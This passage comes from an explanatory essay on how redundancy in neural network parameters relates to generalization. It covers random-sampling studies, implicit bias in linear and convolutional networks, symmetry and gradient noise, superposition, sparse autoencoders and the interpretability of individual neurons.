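In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), Ge Zhang applied one of these methods to a small network trained on a dataset of spirals. Among settings with no training errors, those with the largest volume had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied larger datasets in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026). According to Pakman and colleagues, the largest volume at low training loss often had test performance at least as good as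 that of highly optimized training. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports a related advantage on modular arithmetic. Networks that had learned the task then had to memorize new, noisy data. Networks sampled according to volume kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common optimizer, fell to about 75%.

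Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained why Peleg and Hein's results differed from those of Yang and colleagues. They tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, divided equally among ten classes. Every weight in their networks was −1 or 1, so volume was a count of weight settings. Their base network had 75,958 weights, giving 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings.

Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Among settings that fit all the training data, guess and check will most likely end near the test accuracy where g is largest. Pakman and colleagues estimated g with the Wang–Landau method, which takes a random walk through the settings. At each step, the algorithm flips a few weights and calculates the new accuracies A′ and Q′. It accepts the change with probability

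min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)),

using its current estimates of g. Suppose one pair of accuracies appears to have 1,000 times as many settings as another. The algorithm always accepts a proposed move from the common pair to the rare one, but accepts the reverse move only once in 1,000 attempts. With correct estimates, the walk would spend equal time at every pair of accuracies, however rare.

All the estimates start equal. After each step, the algorithm multiplies the estimate for the current pair by a factor that starts at about 2.718. This makes the walk less likely to return to that pair. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, the algorithm replaces the factor with its square root and starts counting visits again. It stops when the factor is within 0.00001 of 1. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks over overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged settings between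 them. The longest run took 645 hours.

The table gives the test accuracy at the peak of g, followed by the accuracy of gradient descent using all the training images at every step. The deeper network has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has 128 hidden neurons instead of 64.

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
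| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

The accuracy gap between full gradient descent and random sampling was smaller with 600 images than with 30 in every row, but it never closed. For the base network on MNIST, it fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. For the deeper MNIST network, it rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Stochastic gradient descent was less accurate than full gradient descent on the base MNIST network. With 600 images, it reached 81.7%, 6.7 points more than sampling.

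The accuracy gap narrows partly because both accuracies are approaching 100%. With 30 images, the sampled base network made 1.7 times as many errors on MNIST as the trained one, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The evidence that sampling catches up therefore depends partly on whether we compare differences in accuracy or ratios of errors.

As the data increased, the test accuracies of the fitting settings also clustered more tightly around the peak. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most with little data, and that the architecture has more influence as data increases. Their networks and datasets are small, so the results don't establish that the gap would close at ordinary scales. The networks' weights are also limited to −1 and 1, which excludes the zero weights used to make neurons idle in the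 narrow-teacher theorem.

Unlike Peleg and Hein, they found that extra width usually helped sampling. It raised sampled accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of the six comparisons and lowered it by 0.1 points in the other.

### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of parameter settings that are close to a trained network's and produce similar behaviour. This volume gives the probability that randomly drawn parameters would land in that neighbourhood. They found smaller neighbourhoods around networks that overfitted and generalized badly, which is consistent with a link between volume and generalization.

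Pakman and colleagues tested a hypothesis about the volume of all the parameter settings that fit the training data, which they distinguish from the volume of the neighbourhood around a single trained network. A well-trained network could have a larger neighbourhood than an overfitted one even if most of the settings that fit the data, by volume, lie elsewhere and generalize less well.

Random guessing near the trained weights of a large language model can be practical. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made small random changes to the weights of pretrained models, kept the versions that scored best on a task, and combined their answers by majority vote. On models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, a vote among 50 versions mostly matched or outperformed standard methods of further training. Part of the improvement came from better-formatted answers.

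Gan and Isola sampled random changes to the weights of models that gradient descent had already trained. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, the share of changes that improved performance grew with model size, though the changes tended to help with some tasks and hurt others. Guessing from scratch remains impractical because useful settings are extremely rare around untrained weights.

### When width hurts sampling

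*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that width can affect random sampling and gradient descent very differently. The setting is again matrix factorization, with a low-rank true matrix and too few measurements to determine it. The width is the inner dimension of the factors, which is always large enough to allow any rank. Guess and check redraws all the factors at random until the training loss is below a fixed threshold.

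As the width grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing a single setting and ignoring the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. This happens because each entry of the product is a sum of many random contributions, and in the limit the entries behave like independent Gaussian variables. Measuring one part of the matrix then provides no information about the rest.

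Suppose we know that three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are 1. If the matrix has rank one, the fourth entry must also be 1. But if we draw very wide factors at random and keep only the products that match the three known entries, the fourth entry is distributed almost as if we knew nothing about the others.

Adding up many products also weakens the preference for zero in the nine-settings example. A single product there is zero 56% of the time, but the sum of a thousand independent products is zero only about 2% of the time. The sum's distribution is almost bell-shaped, with no spike at zero.

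The added redundancy destroys generalization under guess and check but is harmless under gradient descent. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for two factors without an activation function, where the measurements satisfy a restricted isometry property for low-rank matrices. In this setting, gradient descent recovers the matrix with low error from a sufficiently small random start, and its probability of success increases with width.

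Depth has the opposite effect on guess and check. When we multiply many random matrices, one direction dominates, so the product gets close to rank one. If the true matrix also has rank one, a random product that fits the measurements will probably be close to it. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of failure falls at least as fast as one over the depth. The proof assumes no activation function, suitable measurements, a true matrix with norm 1, and random products rescaled to the same norm. If the true matrix had high rank, this bias toward low rank would be a disadvantage.

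In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, which agrees with the theorems. Peleg and Hein found that guess and check did worse with depth on images, so the benefit does not carry over to every network. The result on width keeps the training threshold fixed as the width grows, so it does not rule out that a strict enough threshold could make guess and check work at any given width.

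The width theorem is compatible with the Gaussian process experiments, in which infinitely wide networks generalized well, because the inputs differ. In the proof, each column of the matrix is the output of a network whose input has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These inputs are perpendicular, and the theorem covers activations such as tanh, for which a very wide random network gives independent outputs on perpendicular inputs. Two images of the same digit usually overlap a great deal, so a wide random network tends to give them similar outputs, and the label of one helps predict the label of the other.

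## Same functions, different redundancy

Changing a network's depth or width usually changes both its redundancy and the functions it can compute. To isolate the effect of redundancy, we can keep the functions fixed and change only how the parameters express them. Linear networks allow this because stacked linear layers still compute a linear function.

### Linear predictors written in different ways

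Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues studied binary classification in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018), using a linear predictor β that classifies an input x by the sign of β·x. If some β classifies every training example correctly, scaling it up lowers the exponential loss they used. The weights then grow without bound, and only the direction of β matters. When β is trained directly, it converges to the direction of the l2 maximum-margin solution, the shortest β for which β·x is at least 1 on every example of one class and at most −1 on every example of the other.

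They compared this with two redundant versions. In a fully connected linear network, β is a product of weight matrices. In their convolutional network, each hidden layer performs a circular convolution with a filter as long as the input, and the last layer is fully connected. Both networks can express every linear predictor. Gradient descent on the fully connected network reaches the same maximum-margin solution as training β directly, whatever the depth. On a convolutional network with L layers, it instead favours a small sum of |β̂|^(2/L), where β̂ are the Fourier coefficients of β, and therefore predictors made of few frequencies.

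A convolution multiplies each frequency by its own number, so every Fourier coefficient of β is a product of L numbers, one per layer. These are the factored weights from an earlier section, applied to frequencies. In the fully connected network, rotating the first weight matrix can produce any rotation of β without changing the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The smallest weight norm that produces β therefore depends only on the length of β, not its direction.

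Suppose the only training example is (2, 1), with label 1. With two inputs, the Fourier coefficients are the sum and the difference of the two weights, each divided by √2. The table also includes a network in which each weight is a product of two factors. I scaled each β so that its output on the training example is 1.

| Parameterization | β | Output at (1, −1.5) | Output at (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
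| Direct or fully connected | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Convolutional, two layers | (0.33, 0.33) | −0.17 | 0.67 |
| Two factors per weight | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

No two rows agree on the class of both new inputs, although all three models can express the same predictors.

The amount of redundancy does not explain the differences. For 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the fully connected network has 10,100 weights and the convolutional one has 200. The fully connected network is far more redundant, yet it has the same preference as 100 weights trained directly.

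The theorems describe where training ends, so a difference in training speed cannot explain them. They assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. For convolutional networks with more than two layers, they show only that training reaches a stationary point of the penalty, which may not be its minimum. The result for fully connected networks also requires a single output. Gunasekar and colleagues note that with two layers and several outputs, training favors a small nuclear norm, which direct training does not.

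### Which preferences an architecture can produce

In *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021) define a function's representation cost as the smallest squared norm of any weights that produce it. This is R(f) from the section on frames. Weight decay on the parameters is equivalent to penalizing R(f).

For a linear network with one hidden layer and one output, they give a formula for the cost. Each hidden neuron contributes a piece of β that involves only the inputs connected to it. The cost is twice the total length of the pieces, minimized over all ways of splitting β among the neurons. The table shows the cost of three predictors when the hidden layer has one neuron per input, one per pair of inputs, or one neuron connected to all three inputs.

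| Inputs per hidden neuron | Weights | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Two | 9 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| Three | 4 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.46 |

The first row is twice the l1 norm and the last is twice the l2 norm. In the middle row, spreading a given length over two inputs instead of one doesn't increase the penalty, but using a third input does. The middle network has the most weights, yet its bias toward sparsity lies between those of the other two. Adding a neuron to the last network doesn't change the penalty, because the new neuron can only produce pieces that the existing one already could.

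A parameterization with no redundancy can produce preferences that some redundant networks cannot. Dai and colleagues consider linear networks without shared weights in which every path from input to output has the same length. These networks can produce the penalty Σ|βᵢ|ᵖ only if 2/p is a whole number, so p can be 2, 1 or 2/3 but not 1.2. They also cannot produce the elastic net, a common penalty that adds the l1 and l2 norms. The one-to-one parameterization of Chou and colleagues can produce Σ|βᵢ|ᵖ for any p, because the square of its parameter is |w|ᵖ.

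Skip connections make the preference depend on the size of the weights. For example, if w = a + uv, the smallest possible value of a² + u² + v² is w² when |w| is at most 1 and 2|w| − 1 when |w| is larger, so the penalty is l2-like for small weights and l1-like for large ones. Dai and colleagues prove a general version, in which the shallowest path determines the penalty on small functions and the deepest path determines the penalty on large ones. For very deep linear networks with skip connections, *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) finds a preference intermediate between minimizing the nuclear norm and minimizing the rank.

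### A sparse target that fully connected networks miss

Being able to rotate weights without penalty can be a serious handicap. In *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid, 2020), the inputs are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular. The label is one of the d features. After k examples, any network with a fully connected first layer, trained by gradient descent from a suitable random start, has an expected squared error of at least about 1 − k/d, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. With 1,024 features, the expected error after 512 examples is still at least about 0.5.

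The proof uses rotation invariance. If we rotate all the inputs, gradient descent rotates the first-layer weights in the same way, and the predictions stay the same. This also requires a random initialization with no preferred direction, such as Gaussian weights. We can rotate the examples, which are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, so that each lies along its own axis and no two share a nonzero coordinate. Warmuth and colleagues also flip the sign of each example and its label at random, so the labels seen so far give no information about the rest, and the best prediction on an unseen example is zero. Adding layers or changing the activations above the first layer does not help.

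If each weight is written as a square, w = u², gradient descent has an error bound of about (log d)/k, or 0.014 in this example. That bound is for features between 0 and 1, where the lower limit on error for fully connected networks is about 0.125. The squared form allows only nonnegative weights, but the target is a single positive weight, which both the squared form and a direct linear model can express.

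The two models differ in rotation invariance. Writing each weight as a square or as a product uv creates a preference for the coordinate axes, which helps here because the target lies on one of them. If the target were spread evenly over all the features, this preference would not help.

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, find a similar gap when there are more examples than features. Labels are sampled with probabilities that depend on s of the d features. With n examples, every rotation-invariant method has excess loss of at least order d/n, while training with w = uv achieves order s(log d)/n. For 1,000 features, five of them relevant, the second rate is about 29 times smaller, ignoring constants. Because the training loss has a single best β here, the factored model must gain its advantage before it reaches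 that minimum, rather than by choosing among perfect fits. If the learner sees the true probabilities instead of sampled labels, direct training also recovers the target.

*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) also compares networks with and without paired weights on real images from Fashion-MNIST. Both reached 85% accuracy, though the paired version took longer to train. When the researchers doubled the number of inputs by adding random pixels, the network without paired weights, which is rotation-invariant, was worse at filtering them out.

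### Symmetries and gradient noise

Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proposes a general link between redundancy and simple solutions. A loss has a mirror symmetry if reflecting the parameters across some line, plane or larger subspace (the mirror) leaves the loss on every example unchanged. Since the loss is the same on both sides, the gradient at a point on the mirror has no component perpendicular to it. Gradient descent that lands exactly on the mirror therefore stays there.

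Weight decay pulls the parameters towards the mirror, because projecting them orthogonally onto it shortens the parameter vector. Ziyin proves that if the loss has curvature bounded below, strong enough weight decay puts every minimum on the mirror.

Gradient noise can have the same effect. Let s be a small distance from the mirror. A step on one example multiplies s by 1 − λh, where λ is the learning rate and h is the curvature of that example's loss across the mirror. Suppose λh is 0.9 for half the examples and −1 for the other half. The average is −0.05, so gradient descent on all the data multiplies s by 1.05 at each step and moves away from the mirror. Stochastic gradient descent multiplies s by 0.1 or by 2, so a typical pair of steps shrinks s to a fifth of its size. With a learning rate ten times lower, the factors are 0.91 and 1.1. Their product is 1.001, so a typical pair of steps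 moves slightly away from the mirror despite the noise.

The product w = uv has two mirrors, the lines u = v and u = −v. They meet at u = v = 0, where w is zero, so Ziyin's theory predicts sparse weights. A duplicated feature also has a mirror, where the two copies have equal weights, but the model can still compute all its functions there, so being drawn to this mirror favours no function over another. For two neurons in a hidden layer, the mirror is where they are identical, and there the network can compute only what a narrower network could.

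Ziyin tested the prediction on linear regression with 200 inputs, one fresh example per step and no weight decay. When the weights were trained directly, the model did not become sparse at any learning rate. With w = uv, it became sparser as the learning rate rose. The true function was the average of all 200 inputs, so every weight should have been 0.005. The noise therefore produced a preference for sparsity that was wrong for this problem, even though the model saw new data at every step.

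Factoring changed the size of the steps as well as the symmetry. In direct training, noise keeps moving a weight away from zero. With w = uv, the step in u is proportional to v and the step in v is proportional to u, so the noise shrinks as both approach zero. It also shrinks near zero in the one-to-one form w = z|z|. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to w, a step multiplies a positive z by 1 − 2λg, and the same calculation applies near zero. Redundancy therefore does not seem necessary for noise to favour sparsity, though Ziyin's experiment did not include this form.

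In a second experiment, Ziyin trained a product of two 200 × 200 matrices, WU, and noise drove it towards low rank. The rank stayed full when Ziyin replaced the product with (I + W)(I + U), where I is the identity matrix, to remove the symmetry. But adding a constant to a parameter does not change its gradient, and the experiment used no weight decay, so the second model trains exactly like the first one started from matrices shifted by the identity. The comparison therefore tests a different starting point and does not isolate the effect of symmetry.

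Other work also suggests that noise favors low rank. In *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues report that the preference for low rank is stronger with smaller batches and higher learning rates. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2024) show that noise lets deep linear networks with weight decay jump from higher-rank to lower-rank solutions.

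### Drifting among equivalent settings

Noise also moves the parameters among settings that compute the same function. With w = uv, gradient flow never changes u² − v², so the final balance between the factors depends on their initial values. A step of finite size λ multiplies this difference by 1 − λ²g². If |λg| = 0.1 at every step, the difference shrinks by 1% per step and is below 1% of its initial value after 500 steps.

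*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this to a broad class of continuous symmetries. Along each set of equivalent settings, noise pushes the parameters towards the same equilibrium from any starting point, though that equilibrium may lie at infinity. In the paper's matrix factorization experiment, stochastic gradient descent ended where the theory predicted, while ordinary gradient descent from the same start ended an order of magnitude away.

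This drift selects among parameter settings that compute the same function. It can still affect the function indirectly, because the balance between layers determines how the next gradient step changes the output. If the model fits every example exactly, the gradient noise disappears and the drift stops.

The position paper *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the much larger claim that networks learn in jumps as they leave symmetric states, and that they settle in a state whose symmetry matches the complexity of the task. In one experiment, a network started with tiny, almost identical neurons, and its loss fell rapidly at about the times when neurons became distinct. That timing is weak evidence of cause, because a network that needs several different neurons cannot fit the data until they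 differ. The paper also reports similar degrees of symmetry in the attention layers of two image transformers with 80 million and 300 million parameters, as would be expected if symmetry limits complexity regardless of model size.

### Extra linear layers in deep networks

Replacing a weight matrix with a product of several brings the fixed-function comparison closer to practice. The replacement leaves the set of functions unchanged if the inner layers are wide enough. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) measured its effect using effective rank, the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to 1. Two equal singular values give 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33.

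Adding layers to random linear networks lowered their effective rank. Deeper networks also had lower effective rank after training to zero error, so networks with the same expressivity reached different solutions. Networks with depths of four and eight generalized best on that task, while shallower ones ended with too high a rank and deeper ones with too low a rank. In another test, deep ReLU networks had trouble fitting high-rank linear functions even on the training data.

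Extra layers also change the step size in each direction. With four balanced layers, a singular value of 1 moves four times as fast as in direct training, while a singular value of 0.1 moves about an eighth as fast. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient changes, but they conjecture that low-rank solutions also fill more of the parameter space in deeper networks, which is compatible with the step-size explanation. To support this conjecture, they report the same tendency toward low rank in linear networks trained with optimizers that do not use gradients, including random search.

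They also found that adding linear layers to nonlinear networks improved accuracy on CIFAR and ImageNet. But low rank is not always an advantage. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) attached varying numbers of ReLU layers to an image network and found that adding more layers lowered the effective rank of the outputs, but lower rank generally went with worse generalization. Because the added layers were nonlinear, they also changed the set of functions the network could represent.

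### Networks with fewer symmetries

The opposite test is to remove redundancy. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) did this in two ways in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. The first method fixes a few of each neuron's incoming weights at random values, in different positions for different neurons, so that swapping two neurons changes the function. The second replaces the activation function with one that mixes the neurons through a fixed random matrix.

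Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a poor network unless the neurons of one are first reordered to match the other. With some weights fixed, the average often performed well without reordering. Bayesian versions of the modified networks, which learn a distribution over weights, also trained faster and performed better than standard Bayesian networks. These results fit the earlier point that the orderings of distinct neurons don't favour any function.

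The modified networks differ from standard ones in other ways. The fixed weights had to be large to work well. For example, their standard deviation was 1 when that of the trained weights was about 0.03. Any two networks that the researchers averaged also had the same fixed weights, which gave both runs a common reference point. The set of functions stays nearly the same, in that networks with fixed weights can still approximate any ordinary function if the number of fixed weights per neuron grows slowly enough with width. Lim and colleagues could not prove this for the new activation.

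### Changing the activation function

The activation function affects how parameter settings are divided among functions, even when networks with different activations can approximate the same targets. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues (2024) examined untrained networks with random weights, which rules out any effect of gradient descent. ReLU networks mostly computed simple functions, but networks with activations such as sine waves computed more complex functions when their weights were larger.

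In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues learned a new activation function for each task. On images, the best activations were close to ReLUs. On some tabular data, regression problems and modular arithmetic, activations that favoured more complex functions did better. They also helped with shortcut learning, where a network relies on an easy feature that stops working on new data. These networks were trained by gradient descent, and changing the activation changes the gradients as well as the volumes, so we can't attribute the improvements to volume alone.

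## Overcomplete features inside trained networks

A network's activity can be redundant as well as its parameters, and the two kinds of redundancy are easy to confuse. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. Many researchers treat this vector as a sum of features, such as "this text is French" or "this is a legal citation", where each feature is a direction multiplied by a strength. If a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, the directions form an overcomplete dictionary, and many lists of feature strengths give the same activation vector.

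Either kind of redundancy can change without the other. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, we can multiply a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix and the weights applied to them by its inverse. This changes the parameters but not the function or the number of features per dimension. Packing more features into the layer usually does change the function.

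Superposition means that a network represents more features, as directions, than its activations have dimensions. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this from polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several unrelated features. If a layer has two neurons and represents two unrelated features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features and are therefore polysemantic. The features are not in superposition, however, because the layer has as many dimensions as features.

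### Storing two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list x of n features into m numbers and then recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The features are independent, and each is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

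With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the network kept only the five most important features when all features were always active. A version without the ReLU kept only those five at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the network stored more features as they became sparser, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. The network can store the first feature and output the average for the second, which gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store both with W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is active, the sign of h identifies it and the ReLU removes the false signal for the other, so the network recovers both values exactly. Errors occur only when both features are active, which gives a loss of p²/3.

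| Probability that a feature is active | Store one feature | Store both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Storing both gives a lower loss than storing one when p is below 4/7. Without the ReLU, storing both this way gives twice the loss of storing one, however sparse the features are, because each active feature causes an error in the other.

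When all features were equally important and equally sparse, they formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension given to each feature and found values clustered at 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. The triangle is the frame described in the section on frames, with three vectors 120 degrees apart. In a tight frame of n unit vectors in m dimensions, this fraction is 1/A, or m/n, for every vector. Elhage and colleagues think the shapes may be partly specific to their toy model, but are more confident that superposition occurs in real networks.

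The toy model has redundant parameters too. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the function and its loss stay the same. The loss can differ between arranging five features as a pentagon and arranging four as two opposite pairs with the fifth dropped, because those are different functions. Training did not always find the arrangement with the lower loss, so with two hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

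Compressed sensing needs on the order of k log(n/k) measurements to recover n numbers when k of them are nonzero, which limits how many features a layer can hold. If each of n features is active with probability p, about pn are active at once, so the number of dimensions m must be at least on the order of np log(1/p). Ignoring constants, a layer can hold about 22 features per dimension if each is active 1% of the time, and about 145 if each is active 0.1% of the time. The toy model cannot exceed this limit because it recovers its features with one linear map and a ReLU, which is much weaker than a general recovery algorithm.

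### Sparse coding in a single step

If a layer's activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, finding the directions is a sparse coding problem. The activation vectors take the place of Olshausen and Field's image patches. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Dz.

Here x is an activation vector, the columns of D are the atoms, and the entries of z, called latents, are their coefficients. Training adjusts E, b and D together to make x̂ close to x while keeping z sparse, for instance with an l1 penalty.

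A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces sparse coding's separate minimization for each input with a single ReLU layer, like the one-round approximation in Murdock and colleagues' work. This is fast enough to process billions of words, but it restricts which features the SAE can pick out.

Suppose a dictionary has atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and each activation vector is one of these atoms multiplied by a positive strength. Minimizing the l1 norm always finds the right atom, but no ReLU encoder can do so. For the diagonal atom's latent to equal that atom's strength at every strength, its bias must be zero. The latent is then on for everything on one side of a line through the origin. Any side that contains the diagonal atom also contains at least one of the other two, so the latent turns on for that atom as well.

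A TopK encoder keeps only the k largest latents. With k = 1 and E = Dᵀ, it identifies all three atoms at every strength. But the vector (2, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (1, 1), so one latent cannot describe it. With k = 2, the same encoder also activates the diagonal latent when the input is just (1, 0). A ReLU encoder therefore suits features that a hyperplane can separate from the rest, and a TopK encoder suits inputs that each contain about the same number of features. If the network's features are arranged differently, the SAE will still return a dictionary, but the encoder will have partly shaped it.

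### Different seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the dictionary depends on random starting weights. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order for both SAEs.

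An SAE's latents can be in any order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

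Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description accurately predicted when it was active. Its partner in the other SAE, which had a similarity of 0.10 to it, responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English.

With nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. As SAEs were added, this share fitted a curve that levels off above zero much better than one that falls to zero. Each SAE may be finding a different part of a common pool of features, in which case more seeds should gradually find the whole pool. If such a pool exists, it must be much larger than these dictionaries.

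Agreement fell as the SAEs got larger or used more latents per input, and rose with longer training. At the same sparsity, agreement was higher between SAEs with an l1 penalty than between TopK SAEs. Earlier work with smaller l1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the training loss. In Sulam and colleagues' experiments, how often an atom was used helped show whether it was correct. Frequency is less reliable for these latents. The rarest were mostly unshared, but many other unshared latents were active more often than latents that all nine SAEs had found.

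A feature that appears with every seed may still reveal little about what the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to a growing number of cases in which SAEs and other methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the structure probably comes from its inputs. Text is made of rare, recurring parts, and a random layer can preserve much of that structure. Agreement between seeds shows that the activations constrain the dictionary. To attribute a feature to training, researchers also need to show that it is missing from a random network, or that changing it alters the output as expected.

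Even the assumption that features are directions may fail. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes one vector trained to produce four different behaviours when added to a model's activations at four different lengths. If a direction stood for one feature and length for its strength, a longer vector should have produced more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model towards one task but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt optimized these vectors to behave this way, so the results do not establish how often ordinary activations behave similarly.

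### The case for neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. The AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, and cited a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several studies from 2026 dispute that conclusion.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main examples of superposition. One of them was InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. When Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many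 kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

The toy model behaved differently, but most of its experiments used independent features, which have no broader concept to merge into. Real features are often related, and a network short of space can merge them to save room.

Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The figures are preliminary, and he stresses that they depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as a single job that has spread to related cases, even though the text "do it yourself" does not contain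 "iy".

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This figure is not comparable to Cammarata's, because it would not count a neuron that contributed unrelated concepts on different occasions.

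Facts were still spread across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, although most of the changed neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant function, though some were polysemantic.

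In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, explaining one prediction may therefore require hundreds of thousands of them. The study measured only sparsity and did not test the 90% estimate.

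### What remains overcomplete

The neurons in a transformer form an overcomplete dictionary, so the overcomplete picture would hold even if individual neurons were interpretable. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336) and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, which gives 112 vectors per dimension.

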